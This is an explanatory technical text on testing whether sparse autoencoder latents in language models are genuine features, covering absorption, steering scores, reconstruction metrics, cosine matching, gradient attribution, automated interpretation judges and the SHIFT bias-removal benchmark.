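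Sometimes the feature had split in an easily understood way. One SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on one latent, then two, and so on, and counted a split when an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test. Splitting does little harm as long as the experimenter finds all the parts.

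A more serious problem is absorption, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one already includes its direction. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to fire on words that start with S, though its F1 of 0.81 implies that it missed at most about a third of them. It missed "short", which instead activated latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word. Ablating latent 6510 on "short" would do nothing because its value is already zero, even though the model can spell the word.

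To find which latent mattered, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents active on "short" and measured the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it added a similar amount of the probe direction. When they removed that direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model was using "starts with S", but through a latent that someone would have labelled "short".

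This happens because of the sparsity term in the SAE's loss. As with the "French praise" latent in Dictionary B, a single latent for the combination adds less to that term than two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four planted features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

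"A is for Absorption" counted an absorption only when the probe recognised the letter, no latent for that letter fired, and one other latent, whose direction partly matched the probe's, had a much larger effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The paper found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds for Gemma, and more in larger and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where the expected latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the letter together.

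The ablation test cannot detect absorption after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the word's first letter to the end of the prompt, and ablations at the word itself have little effect. A true feature can therefore fail a test applied too late in the network, as the board representation did in the last layers of Othello-GPT.

### Detecting a concept and promoting it

A latent's name usually comes from the inputs that activate it, and experimenters often expect steering with the latent to make the model write about the same thing. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that this expectation is often wrong. For each latent, they multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output weights and took the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. To compute the output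 score, they strongly steered the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and followed the highest-ranked token on the list:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Output score = P after steering − P before steering

One latent in an early layer fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Anyone who had predicted more uses of "primary" would have called the test a failure, although later layers apparently respond to the latent as they would to the word itself. Another latent, whose list consists of forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent text about hair. In the two Gemma-2 models tested, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers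 and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored highly on both.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose latents for steering. They tested these on AxBench, a benchmark whose developers had reported poor results for SAEs. The AxBench score combines whether the text contains the concept, is fluent, and follows the instructions.

| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
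|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's headline improvement of two to three times compares the filtered latents with AxBench's figures. Selection improved on the score from the paper's own repeat of the experiment by 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31. These gains are still substantial, and they suggest that some of the earlier failures came from choosing latents that detect a concept but do not promote it.

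The usual selection rules can also miss latents that work. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering, and that others close to the probe's direction often steer about as well. Latents also differ in how strongly they need to be steered. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict the required strength from how close a latent's decoder direction is to its neighbours. An experimenter who uses one strength for every latent will therefore reject some that needed stronger steering.

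### Effects that change with the context

Even a latent with a consistent role may have no consistent effect on particular words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares latents linked to stable facts, such as a city's country, with latents linked to operations such as copying. In one task, Gemma-2-2B is given a random series of words followed by "enlarged", and later has to write "enlarged" when the same series returns. A latent that supports copying should promote "enlarged" in this prompt and another word in the next.

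They first checked that the latents for such operations mattered. In a task where the model must learn which words go with which label, ablating nine latents of one SAE reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 percent. Ablating nine random latents with similar activity left it at 94 percent on average. The chosen latents reduced accuracy more than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest drop was only 4 points, compared with 2 for the random latents.

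Hoang and colleagues then ablated latents one at a time in many contexts and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. If a latent always had the same effect, these changes would point in the same direction, and their average pairwise cosine similarity would be close to 1. Few latents had an average near 1. The effects of latents for facts often varied along a small number of directions, while the effects of latents for operations were mostly scattered.

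A test that averages the effect of ablation on one fixed word over many prompts could therefore find almost no effect for a latent that the model needs every time. For a copying latent, we should predict that ablation lowers the probability of whichever word is to be copied.

### Follow-up checks after a failed test

Each explanation for a missing effect suggests a further experiment.

| Possible explanation | Follow-up check | Result that would support it |
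|---|---|---|
| The edit did not change the feature | Read the feature with a separate probe after the edit | The probe still reports the old value |
| The model had already used or moved the information | Replace the whole activation there, then at an earlier layer | Only the earlier replacement changes the output |
| The replacement value or strength was unsuitable | Try several, and flip the feature in both directions | A value from real inputs has the predicted effect |
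| Other latents carry part of the feature | Remove the probe's direction from the whole activation | The effect appears |
| Later parts compensate | Hold them at their normal outputs during the ablation | The effect appears |
| There is a second copy | Ablate the candidate together with possible copies | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones |

The last two checks can give different results. In the name task, Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. But in the network that uses max(a, b), neuron b does not respond to the ablation of a, so holding b at its normal value changes nothing and only joint ablation reveals the redundancy.

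Finding the copy is harder, because there are too many combinations of parts to try them all. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single parts in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Their method ablates the known part first, then measures how much the effect of ablating every other part grows. In the max(a, b) network, ablating b has no effect while a is intact but changes the maximum by 1 once a is ablated, whereas ablating an unconnected neuron has no effect in either case. On the name task, the method ranked a backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed on the intact model. It was much less accurate elsewhere, and across four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between the growth in effect and the measured repair was only 0.12. The method is therefore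 better for suggesting possible backups than for confirming them.

The hypothesis is probably wrong for the inputs and output tested if replacing the whole activation changes the output, the edit to the candidate was complete, and none of the other checks reveals an effect. Enlarging the ablation until something breaks can make a false hypothesis look true, because removing enough of any network will damage it. An effect that appears only after joint ablation should therefore be larger than the effect of removing the same number of other parts with similar activity, as it was for the copying latents.

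## Automated scores computed from activations

A flip test needs extra runs of the model for every candidate and every test input. An SAE for a small language model such as Gemma-2-2B can have more than 70,000 latents, so researchers rarely test them all. They usually rank latents, or whole dictionaries, by proxy scores computed from recorded activations, then run interventions on only a few of the best. This makes sense only if the network is more likely to use candidates with high scores.

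### Reconstruction and sparsity

Developers of SAEs usually report how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations and how many latents it needs to do so. The usual measure of reconstruction is

Explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

which is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always giving the average activation. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token. Of two SAEs with the same L0, developers tend to prefer the one with the higher explained variance.

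This preference can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE may use only one latent at a time. The first dictionary contains the true directions. The second replaces (0, 1) with the mixture (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Number of cases | Squared error per case, true directions | Squared error per case, with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
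| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Total error** | **10** | **4** | **0.88** |

The mixture describes the second feature less accurately, but it cuts the total error by 78 percent because the two features often occur together. Both dictionaries have an L0 of 1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. They planted 50 features at right angles to each other, with an average of 11 present in each activation. An SAE limited to 5 active latents (an L0 of 5) learned mixtures of features, but its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also proved that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from it moves away. With an L0 of 11, the SAE found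 all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, it learned some mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

The comparison is therefore misleading when L0 is too low, and nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least, since directions that mix features tend to share components. This method found the correct L0 in their toy model. In Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs it selected were also the best at detecting labelled concepts, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their latents are the model's features.

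Superposition can also let an SAE reconstruct activations better without finding the features. In their later SynthSAEBench experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried "matching pursuit" SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the planted features had to share fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. This is probably because more overlap between features makes it easier for a flexible search to find some combination of latents that fits an activation, whichever features produced it.

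When an SAE isn't sparse, good reconstruction is even weaker evidence that it has found the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on 256 planted features in 64 dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. A typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. In one setting, doubling the length of training made no real difference. These SAEs had 10 to 28 times the true share of active units, so anyone who knew the true sparsity would have noticed the problem.

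Even with the correct sparsity (L0), SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* missed most of the planted features while reconstructing activations fairly well. When some features were much rarer than others, the best type of SAE recovered 43 percent of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9 percent. The recovered features were almost all common ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, but rare features may be exactly what a safety researcher is looking for.

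The same paper suggests a control that works without known features. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary SAE had an explained variance of 0.85. With decoder directions fixed at random values, the score was 0.58, and with directions that could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point, it was 0.79. The last figure is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because a direction that meets this condition can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction in a space this large, so these SAEs could have learned a good deal in training. The comparison with fixed directions is easier to interpret. It shows that learning the directions matters, but that an SAE can explain more than half the variance without learning any.

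Minimising the loss does favour the true features under some conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features become an optimal solution as they become extremely rare, provided that the SAE has enough latents and no two feature directions point even partly the same way. In that limit, almost no activation contains two features at once, so there are almost no combinations to merge. This seems a poor description of a language model, where a single token can be a noun, a country and the start of a sentence.

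A poor reconstruction is still a good reason to distrust an SAE, because the latents are missing information that the activation contains. But explained variance and L0 describe a whole dictionary, so even if they were reliable, they could not identify which latents are true features.

### Geometric match to a known direction

When researchers know a feature's direction, they can score each latent by the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the feature. They count the feature as recovered if the best match exceeds a threshold such as 0.90. Many ignore the sign of the similarity, so a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction also gets a perfect score. The score uses only the decoder, although the encoder determines when the latent fires.

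Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked how often this matters. He trained one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The network dropped ten features and represented the other 22 well. He then trained two SAEs with 128 latents each on its activations, a good one that used four latents at a time and a poor one that used 13. For each of the 22 features, he found the latent with the highest unsigned cosine to the feature, gave the network inputs that contained only that feature, and ablated the latent. Bal called a latent causally inert if it never fired on these inputs, because ablating it then could not change anything.

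He later repeated the experiment with stricter control over the order of the computer's calculations, which led to SAEs with different weights.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: best match was inert | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| First run: inert with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Second run: features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: inert with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 2 | 3 |

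Only one of the 17 matches passed the 0.90 threshold, although the paper's abstract describes the 17 of 22 as 77 percent of features that passed it. The 17 were the best available matches, and the threshold would have excluded the other 16. In the second run, which gives a fairer estimate, 3 of the 18 apparent recoveries in the poor SAE were inert latents, as were 2 of the 22 in the good one. Surprisingly, these five latents had nearly perfect scores, between 0.986 and 0.9998. These numbers come from one small network, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

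This can happen even in one dimension. Suppose a network stores two features, which rarely occur together, in a single number h = x₁ − x₂ and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Feature 1 has direction +1 and feature 2 has direction −1. An SAE trained on h has a latent with value z = ReLU(h) and decoder direction +1. The cosine of this decoder direction is 1 with feature 1 and −1 with feature 2, so the latent is a perfect match for both under an unsigned score.

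The table shows what happens when we ablate this latent or steer with it.

| Situation | z | h after any intervention | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 1 present, latent ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 present | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 present, latent ablated | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither present, steering by −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

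Ablating the latent removes feature 1 but does nothing to feature 2, because the latent was already at zero. Steering by −1 nevertheless produces feature 2, since it creates the same activation that feature 2 would. An alarm built on this latent would never go off for feature 2, even though someone could use the latent's direction to switch the feature on. (The encoder never produces a value of −1, so the steering result is evidence about the direction and not about what the latent detects.)

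All five inert latents in the second run fit this pattern. In the good SAE, for example, latent 78 was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, whose directions in the network were almost exactly opposite. It fired on every input with feature 1 and on none of the 500 inputs with feature 8. Steering with a negative value changed the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

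A signed match would have removed all five cases, because a latent that points the wrong way would score about −1. Bal attributes the cases to the SAE learning one latent for each shared line, but does not report whether the SAE had a separate latent for feature 8. It probably did, because losing feature 8 completely would have added too much error. Each feature is present in 5 percent of inputs, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the loss would add about 0.05 × ⅓ ≈ 0.017 to the SAE's mean squared error if the feature's direction has a length of about 1. The total error for SAEs with these settings was only about 0.011. Matching by unsigned score may therefore have selected the wrong one of two latents that lie almost exactly along the same line.

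Plascencia and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* use signed cosines. SynthSAEBench ignores the sign, but it allows each latent to match only one feature, so latent 78 could not have counted twice.

Signed matching doesn't catch every inert latent. When Bal ran the second experiment on Windows, slightly different rounding added a sixth inert latent, with a cosine of 0.924 and no opposite feature to explain it. The latent narrowly failed to rank among the 13 that this SAE keeps. Running the encoder on inputs that contain the feature and counting how often the matching latent fires would catch both problems. This needs no intervention, but a latent that fires may still have no effect on the output.

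For a language model, the experimenter also has to obtain the known direction. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations in GPT-2 small as the direction. He lowered the threshold to 0.5 because these directions are only estimates. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matching latents was inert. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate of inert latents anywhere from less than 1 percent to nearly 60 percent.

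Only 7 of the 83 concepts had even a moderately good match, and one latent was the best match for eight of the 83, including astronomy, cryptography and law. For the seven, ablating the matching latent typically affected words related to the concept only 1.6 times as much as words for other concepts, compared with 134 times in the good toy SAE. Either the SAE lacks latents for most of these concepts or the estimated directions are poor, and the cosine score cannot show which.

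### Correlations and probe weights

Researchers who want to explain a behaviour often have no direction to compare latents with, so they record latents on many prompts and rank them by how strongly they correlate with the behaviour or by their probe weights. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such scores can predict the effect of an intervention.

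Automated scores computed from activations generally can't identify a network's true features, because different networks can produce the same observations. Suppose two latents, a and b, always have equal values on real prompts. A network that computes F = a and another that computes G = 3b − 2a then give the same output on every real prompt.

| Latent values (a, b) | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
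| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), after ablating a in the second case | 0 | 3 |

The networks agree on every real prompt, so any correlation or probe weight is the same for both. But ablating *a* lowers one network's output by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Guo and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the average edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed activations do not vary. Functions that fit all the observations can then give the edit any effect, positive or negative.

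In their experiments, more than 99.9 percent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions, partly because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, and 11 points can differ in at most ten dimensions. More prompts would cover more of the space. Correlations could still work well in practice despite the proof, since a trained network is not an arbitrary function, but someone has to check this with interventions.

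To make the comparison exact, Guo and colleagues turn the correlation into a prediction. They fit a straight line that relates the output to the latent's direction and multiply its slope by the average size of the edit. They compare this with the first-order effect, which is

E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)].

Here Δ(h) is the edit to the activation h, and the gradient ∇F(h) is the rate at which the output changes with each entry of h. The difference between the two predictions has exactly three parts. The first comes from curvature, when the line through the observed points has a different slope from the function at those points. The second comes from omitted variables, when something the edit leaves unchanged usually changes along with the latent. The third arises when the edit varies between prompts and is largest where the model is most sensitive.

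The paper gives a small example of each. In all three, half the prompts have one activation and half have the other. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the average change in the output when we make the whole edit.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
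| Omitted variable | (−1, −1) or (1, 1) | Second entry | Add 1 to first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying edit | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe is right but the gradient overestimates the effect. The edit starts at x = 2 and lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at x = 2 predicts a fall of 2 because the curve is steepest there. The first-order effect is therefore a good standard only for small edits or for functions that are nearly straight over the range of the edit.

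In language models, omitted variables often include other tokens. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a latent that fires only on earlier ones. For about a third of the latents selected for a task in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe predicted essentially no effect from ablation, but the gradient predicted a noticeable one.

### Ranking by gradients

Gradient-based attribution predicts the effect of an intervention without performing it. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and then runs the calculation backwards once, which gives the gradient g of the chosen output with respect to the activation. If a latent has the value z and the decoder direction d, ablating it removes zd from the activation, so the predicted change in the output is

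−z(d · g).

One backward run covers every latent in the layer, so thousands of candidates cost little more than one.

In the toy review network from the beginning, the gradient of the praise value is (0.6, 0.8). For the French praise review, with activation (7, 1), the formula predicts that ablating neuron 1 lowers the praise value by 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, from 5 to 0.8. The gradient of the French value is (0.8, −0.6), so that value should fall by 7 × 0.8 = 5.6, from 5 to −0.6. Both predictions match the real ablation exactly because this part of the network is linear. Gradients can also help screen for isolation if the experimenter repeats the backward run for outputs that should stay the same, as in the second calculation.

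Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the scores with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical measure of how useful each latent is for predicting the model's output selected 39 latents for this task, ranking latent 102779 first and latent 99439 only 23rd. Ablating latent 102779 barely changed the probability, to 0.353. Ablating latent 99439 raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. This was the only case that met a selection rule written after the main results. Because the rule required the gradient method to do better, the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

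The main experiments provide better evidence. They compare the predicted and actual results of single ablations in four models, on up to nine tasks per model, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The average error is measured in standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
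| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's percentages look much worse than chance because they count a prediction of no change as a wrong sign, and this probe often predicts no change because it reads only the last token. The average errors don't have this problem, and they are also lower for the gradient. A probe that averaged over tokens rarely predicted zero, but its sign was still the opposite of the gradient's for 40 to 54 percent of latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, and for 17 percent in Llama. So ignoring earlier tokens explains only part of the probe's failure.

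Gradients also matched the effects of very small steering edits almost perfectly, where the edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent. This match is less impressive because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change.

The gradient's predictions get worse for larger edits. When Guo and colleagues steered with a change as large as a latent's highest observed activation, the effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for 4 to 24 percent of the selected latents, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the share rose to 65 to 74 percent. The gradient also became less reliable for ranking latents. In 28 combinations of model and task, it always identified the latent with the largest effect when the steps were small, but it did so in 16 at the highest observed activation and in only 5 at five times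 that strength, where guessing would be right in about 3. Mueller, Lee and colleagues steered at about five times the highest observed activation in their grammar experiments, so a gradient could not have replaced their test.

Saturation is one reason for such errors. The function tanh is almost flat at an input of 5, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect of setting that input to zero is close to zero. The output actually falls from about 1 to 0. Redundancy can instead lead to an overestimate. If a network computes max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9, the estimated effect of ablating a is a drop of 1, but the output falls by only 0.1 because the maximum is then b.

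The sum of the predictions for several latents can be wrong even when each prediction is accurate on its own. On a prompt about the most widely spoken language in Italy, Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents. The summed gradients predicted that both ablations would make "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely. The two latents they also ablated separately had behaved almost as predicted. This is a serious problem when looking for backup copies of a feature, because that requires ablating several parts together.

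In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by gradient still had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the statistical measure from the Turkey example in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was not clearly different from zero. These comparisons favor gradient selection because it also selects for large effects. A latent with a large effect may still change unrelated outputs or work through a pathway that real inputs never use, and a gradient taken at a real activation does not show whether the full edit would activate such a pathway.

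Gradients are therefore best for deciding which latents to test first. The experimenter should then run the real intervention on those latents at the strength the claim is about, and also test a random sample of low-ranked latents to estimate how many saturated or redundant latents the ranking missed.

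## Automated scores from language-model judges and downstream tasks

A gradient can show which latents affect an output, but not what each latent represents. Because there are so many latents, researchers usually have language models write and grade descriptions of them. Other scores come from using the latents for a task, such as removing gender bias from a classifier.

### Describing a latent and grading the description

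Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced automated interpretation in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, use a version with four steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE on two million tokens of text, and record when each latent fires.
2. Collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly, plus others chosen with a probability proportional to their activation. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires, and ask a language model to describe the pattern.
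3. Put together 14 unmarked texts. Two are among the strongest, two come from the weighted choice, and ten are random.
4. Show a language model the description and the 14 texts, and ask which of them activate the latent. The score is its accuracy.

Step 4 is called detection. Bills and colleagues instead used simulation, in which the judge predicts the activation on every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation takes a lot of compute. A method called fuzzing takes less, because the judge only sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

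In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average detection score of 0.84 for a widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always answers "no" would score 0.71 if none of the ten random texts activates the latent, by being right in 10 of 14 cases.

The random texts are also easy to reject. Suppose a latent fires only on "garlic", and its description is "texts about cooking". If 1 percent of random texts are about cooking, the judge will get nearly all 14 answers right. But if only one in 20 cooking texts mentions garlic, the description is wrong for 19 of every 20 texts that fit it. The test would need to include cooking texts without garlic to detect these false alarms.

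Grading latents one at a time misses another kind of error. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in Gemma-2-9B that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". Another latent fires only on "state", which the first seems to leave out. Each latent can have an accurate description, so the arbitrary division is visible only when the two are compared.

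Even a perfect description would describe only when the latent fires. The procedure uses only texts and activations, so the score would be the same if the latent had no effect on later layers. A latent can also affect the output in a way that its description doesn't suggest. For example, one latent fires on "primary" and makes the model write "school".

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL in the original work by Bills and colleagues. They first tested whether each neuron fires on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others, counting both missed cases and false alarms as errors. They then used interventions to test whether the neuron carries the concept causally. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons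 had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Single neurons are often polysemantic, so SAE latents might do better, but a high score from a language-model judge would not show that they do.

### Similar scores for untrained networks

If automated interpretation measured what a network has learned, it should give low scores to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector. They used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 latents per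 SAE.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier result that automated interpretation distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

The descriptions of the random networks' latents may be accurate. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for one word, and a judge can easily predict when it will fire. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The fuzzing score didn't reflect this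 difference.

Karvonen and colleagues partly disagree. They compared SAEs on a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B, and the trained model's SAEs scored slightly higher on detection, which they used instead of fuzzing. The difference was much larger in sparse probing, which picks the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without some property, then trains a probe on only those latents. But ordinary probes on the full activations were also more accurate in the trained model (94 percent versus 84 percent), so some of the advantage in sparse probing may come from the model rather than the SAE.

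*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE instead. In some of the constrained SAEs it compares, the decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Constrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing facts about cities and people | 0.72 | 0.73 |

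As with reconstruction, this constraint still allows a lot of learning. The last row is the most surprising because it comes from RAVEL, which swaps one attribute of an entity and checks that the others stay the same. Using an intervention evidently isn't enough to make a test hard to score well on. One possible reason is that SAEBench's version of RAVEL trains a mask on 7,000 examples to choose which latents to swap. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, the search may find a combination that works in almost any dictionary.

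### SHIFT and the Bias in Bios data

Another way to judge latents is to test whether they help with a practical problem. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used them to repair a biased classifier. The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could predict profession from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

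Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use gradients to find the latents, in all parts of the model, that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person look at what activates each latent and which words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with these latents still ablated.

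In Pythia-70M, the first step found 67 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant. The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 percent is ideal. The worst group is whichever group, such as male nurses, has the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
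|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, and the comparison with random latents shows that the choice of latents mattered. Removing neurons instead of latents was less effective, even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to select the 55 neurons most responsible for the bias. Accuracy rose only to 75.5 percent, because the same neurons also helped to identify the profession. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT reached 76 percent without retraining and 95 percent with it.

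Later experiments on Pythia-70M showed that the task was too easy to support strong conclusions about SAEs. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to an SAE on the embedding layer, which gives each token a fixed vector. These latents can detect particular words, such as "she", but nothing that depends on context.

| What the experimenters removed | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 latents | 88.5 | 76.0 |
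| Only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 latents | 84.0 | 58.5 |
| No latents, but gendered words in the data | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The ten embedding latents did more good than the other 45 combined, especially for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, without using an SAE at all, worked as well as SHIFT with retraining. (That classifier read an earlier layer than the others. At the original layer, its accuracy was 86.5 percent.)

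These results count against the dataset more than against the method. SHIFT did remove the bias, but an SAE that had learned only to detect single words would have passed too. Unlike word deletion, SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know in advance that gender is the problem or to have examples that separate it from profession. A harder test would involve a signal that no list of words can capture, such as the difference between a correct answer and one that merely pleases the reader. Even if SHIFT passed, it would still need to be compared with simpler methods.

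### Automating SHIFT

SHIFT depends on a person's judgement, which makes it too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. SAEBench therefore includes two automated versions. The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), trains one probe on biased data and another to predict the unwanted property, such as gender. It ablates the latents that contribute most to the second probe and measures how much the first one improves on balanced data:

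SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

A_biased and A_ablated are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended property. On this scale, the original SHIFT result for Pythia-70M, without retraining, would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. But the automated version needs gender labels to choose the latents, whereas SHIFT was designed to work without them.

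The second version, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), doesn't need biased data. It trains a probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and ablates the latents most relevant to one class at a time:

TPP = average fall in accuracy for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

If removing the "accountant" latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5, the difference is 15 points, or 0.15. A high TPP score therefore requires the latents to have a large effect on their own probe and little effect on the others.

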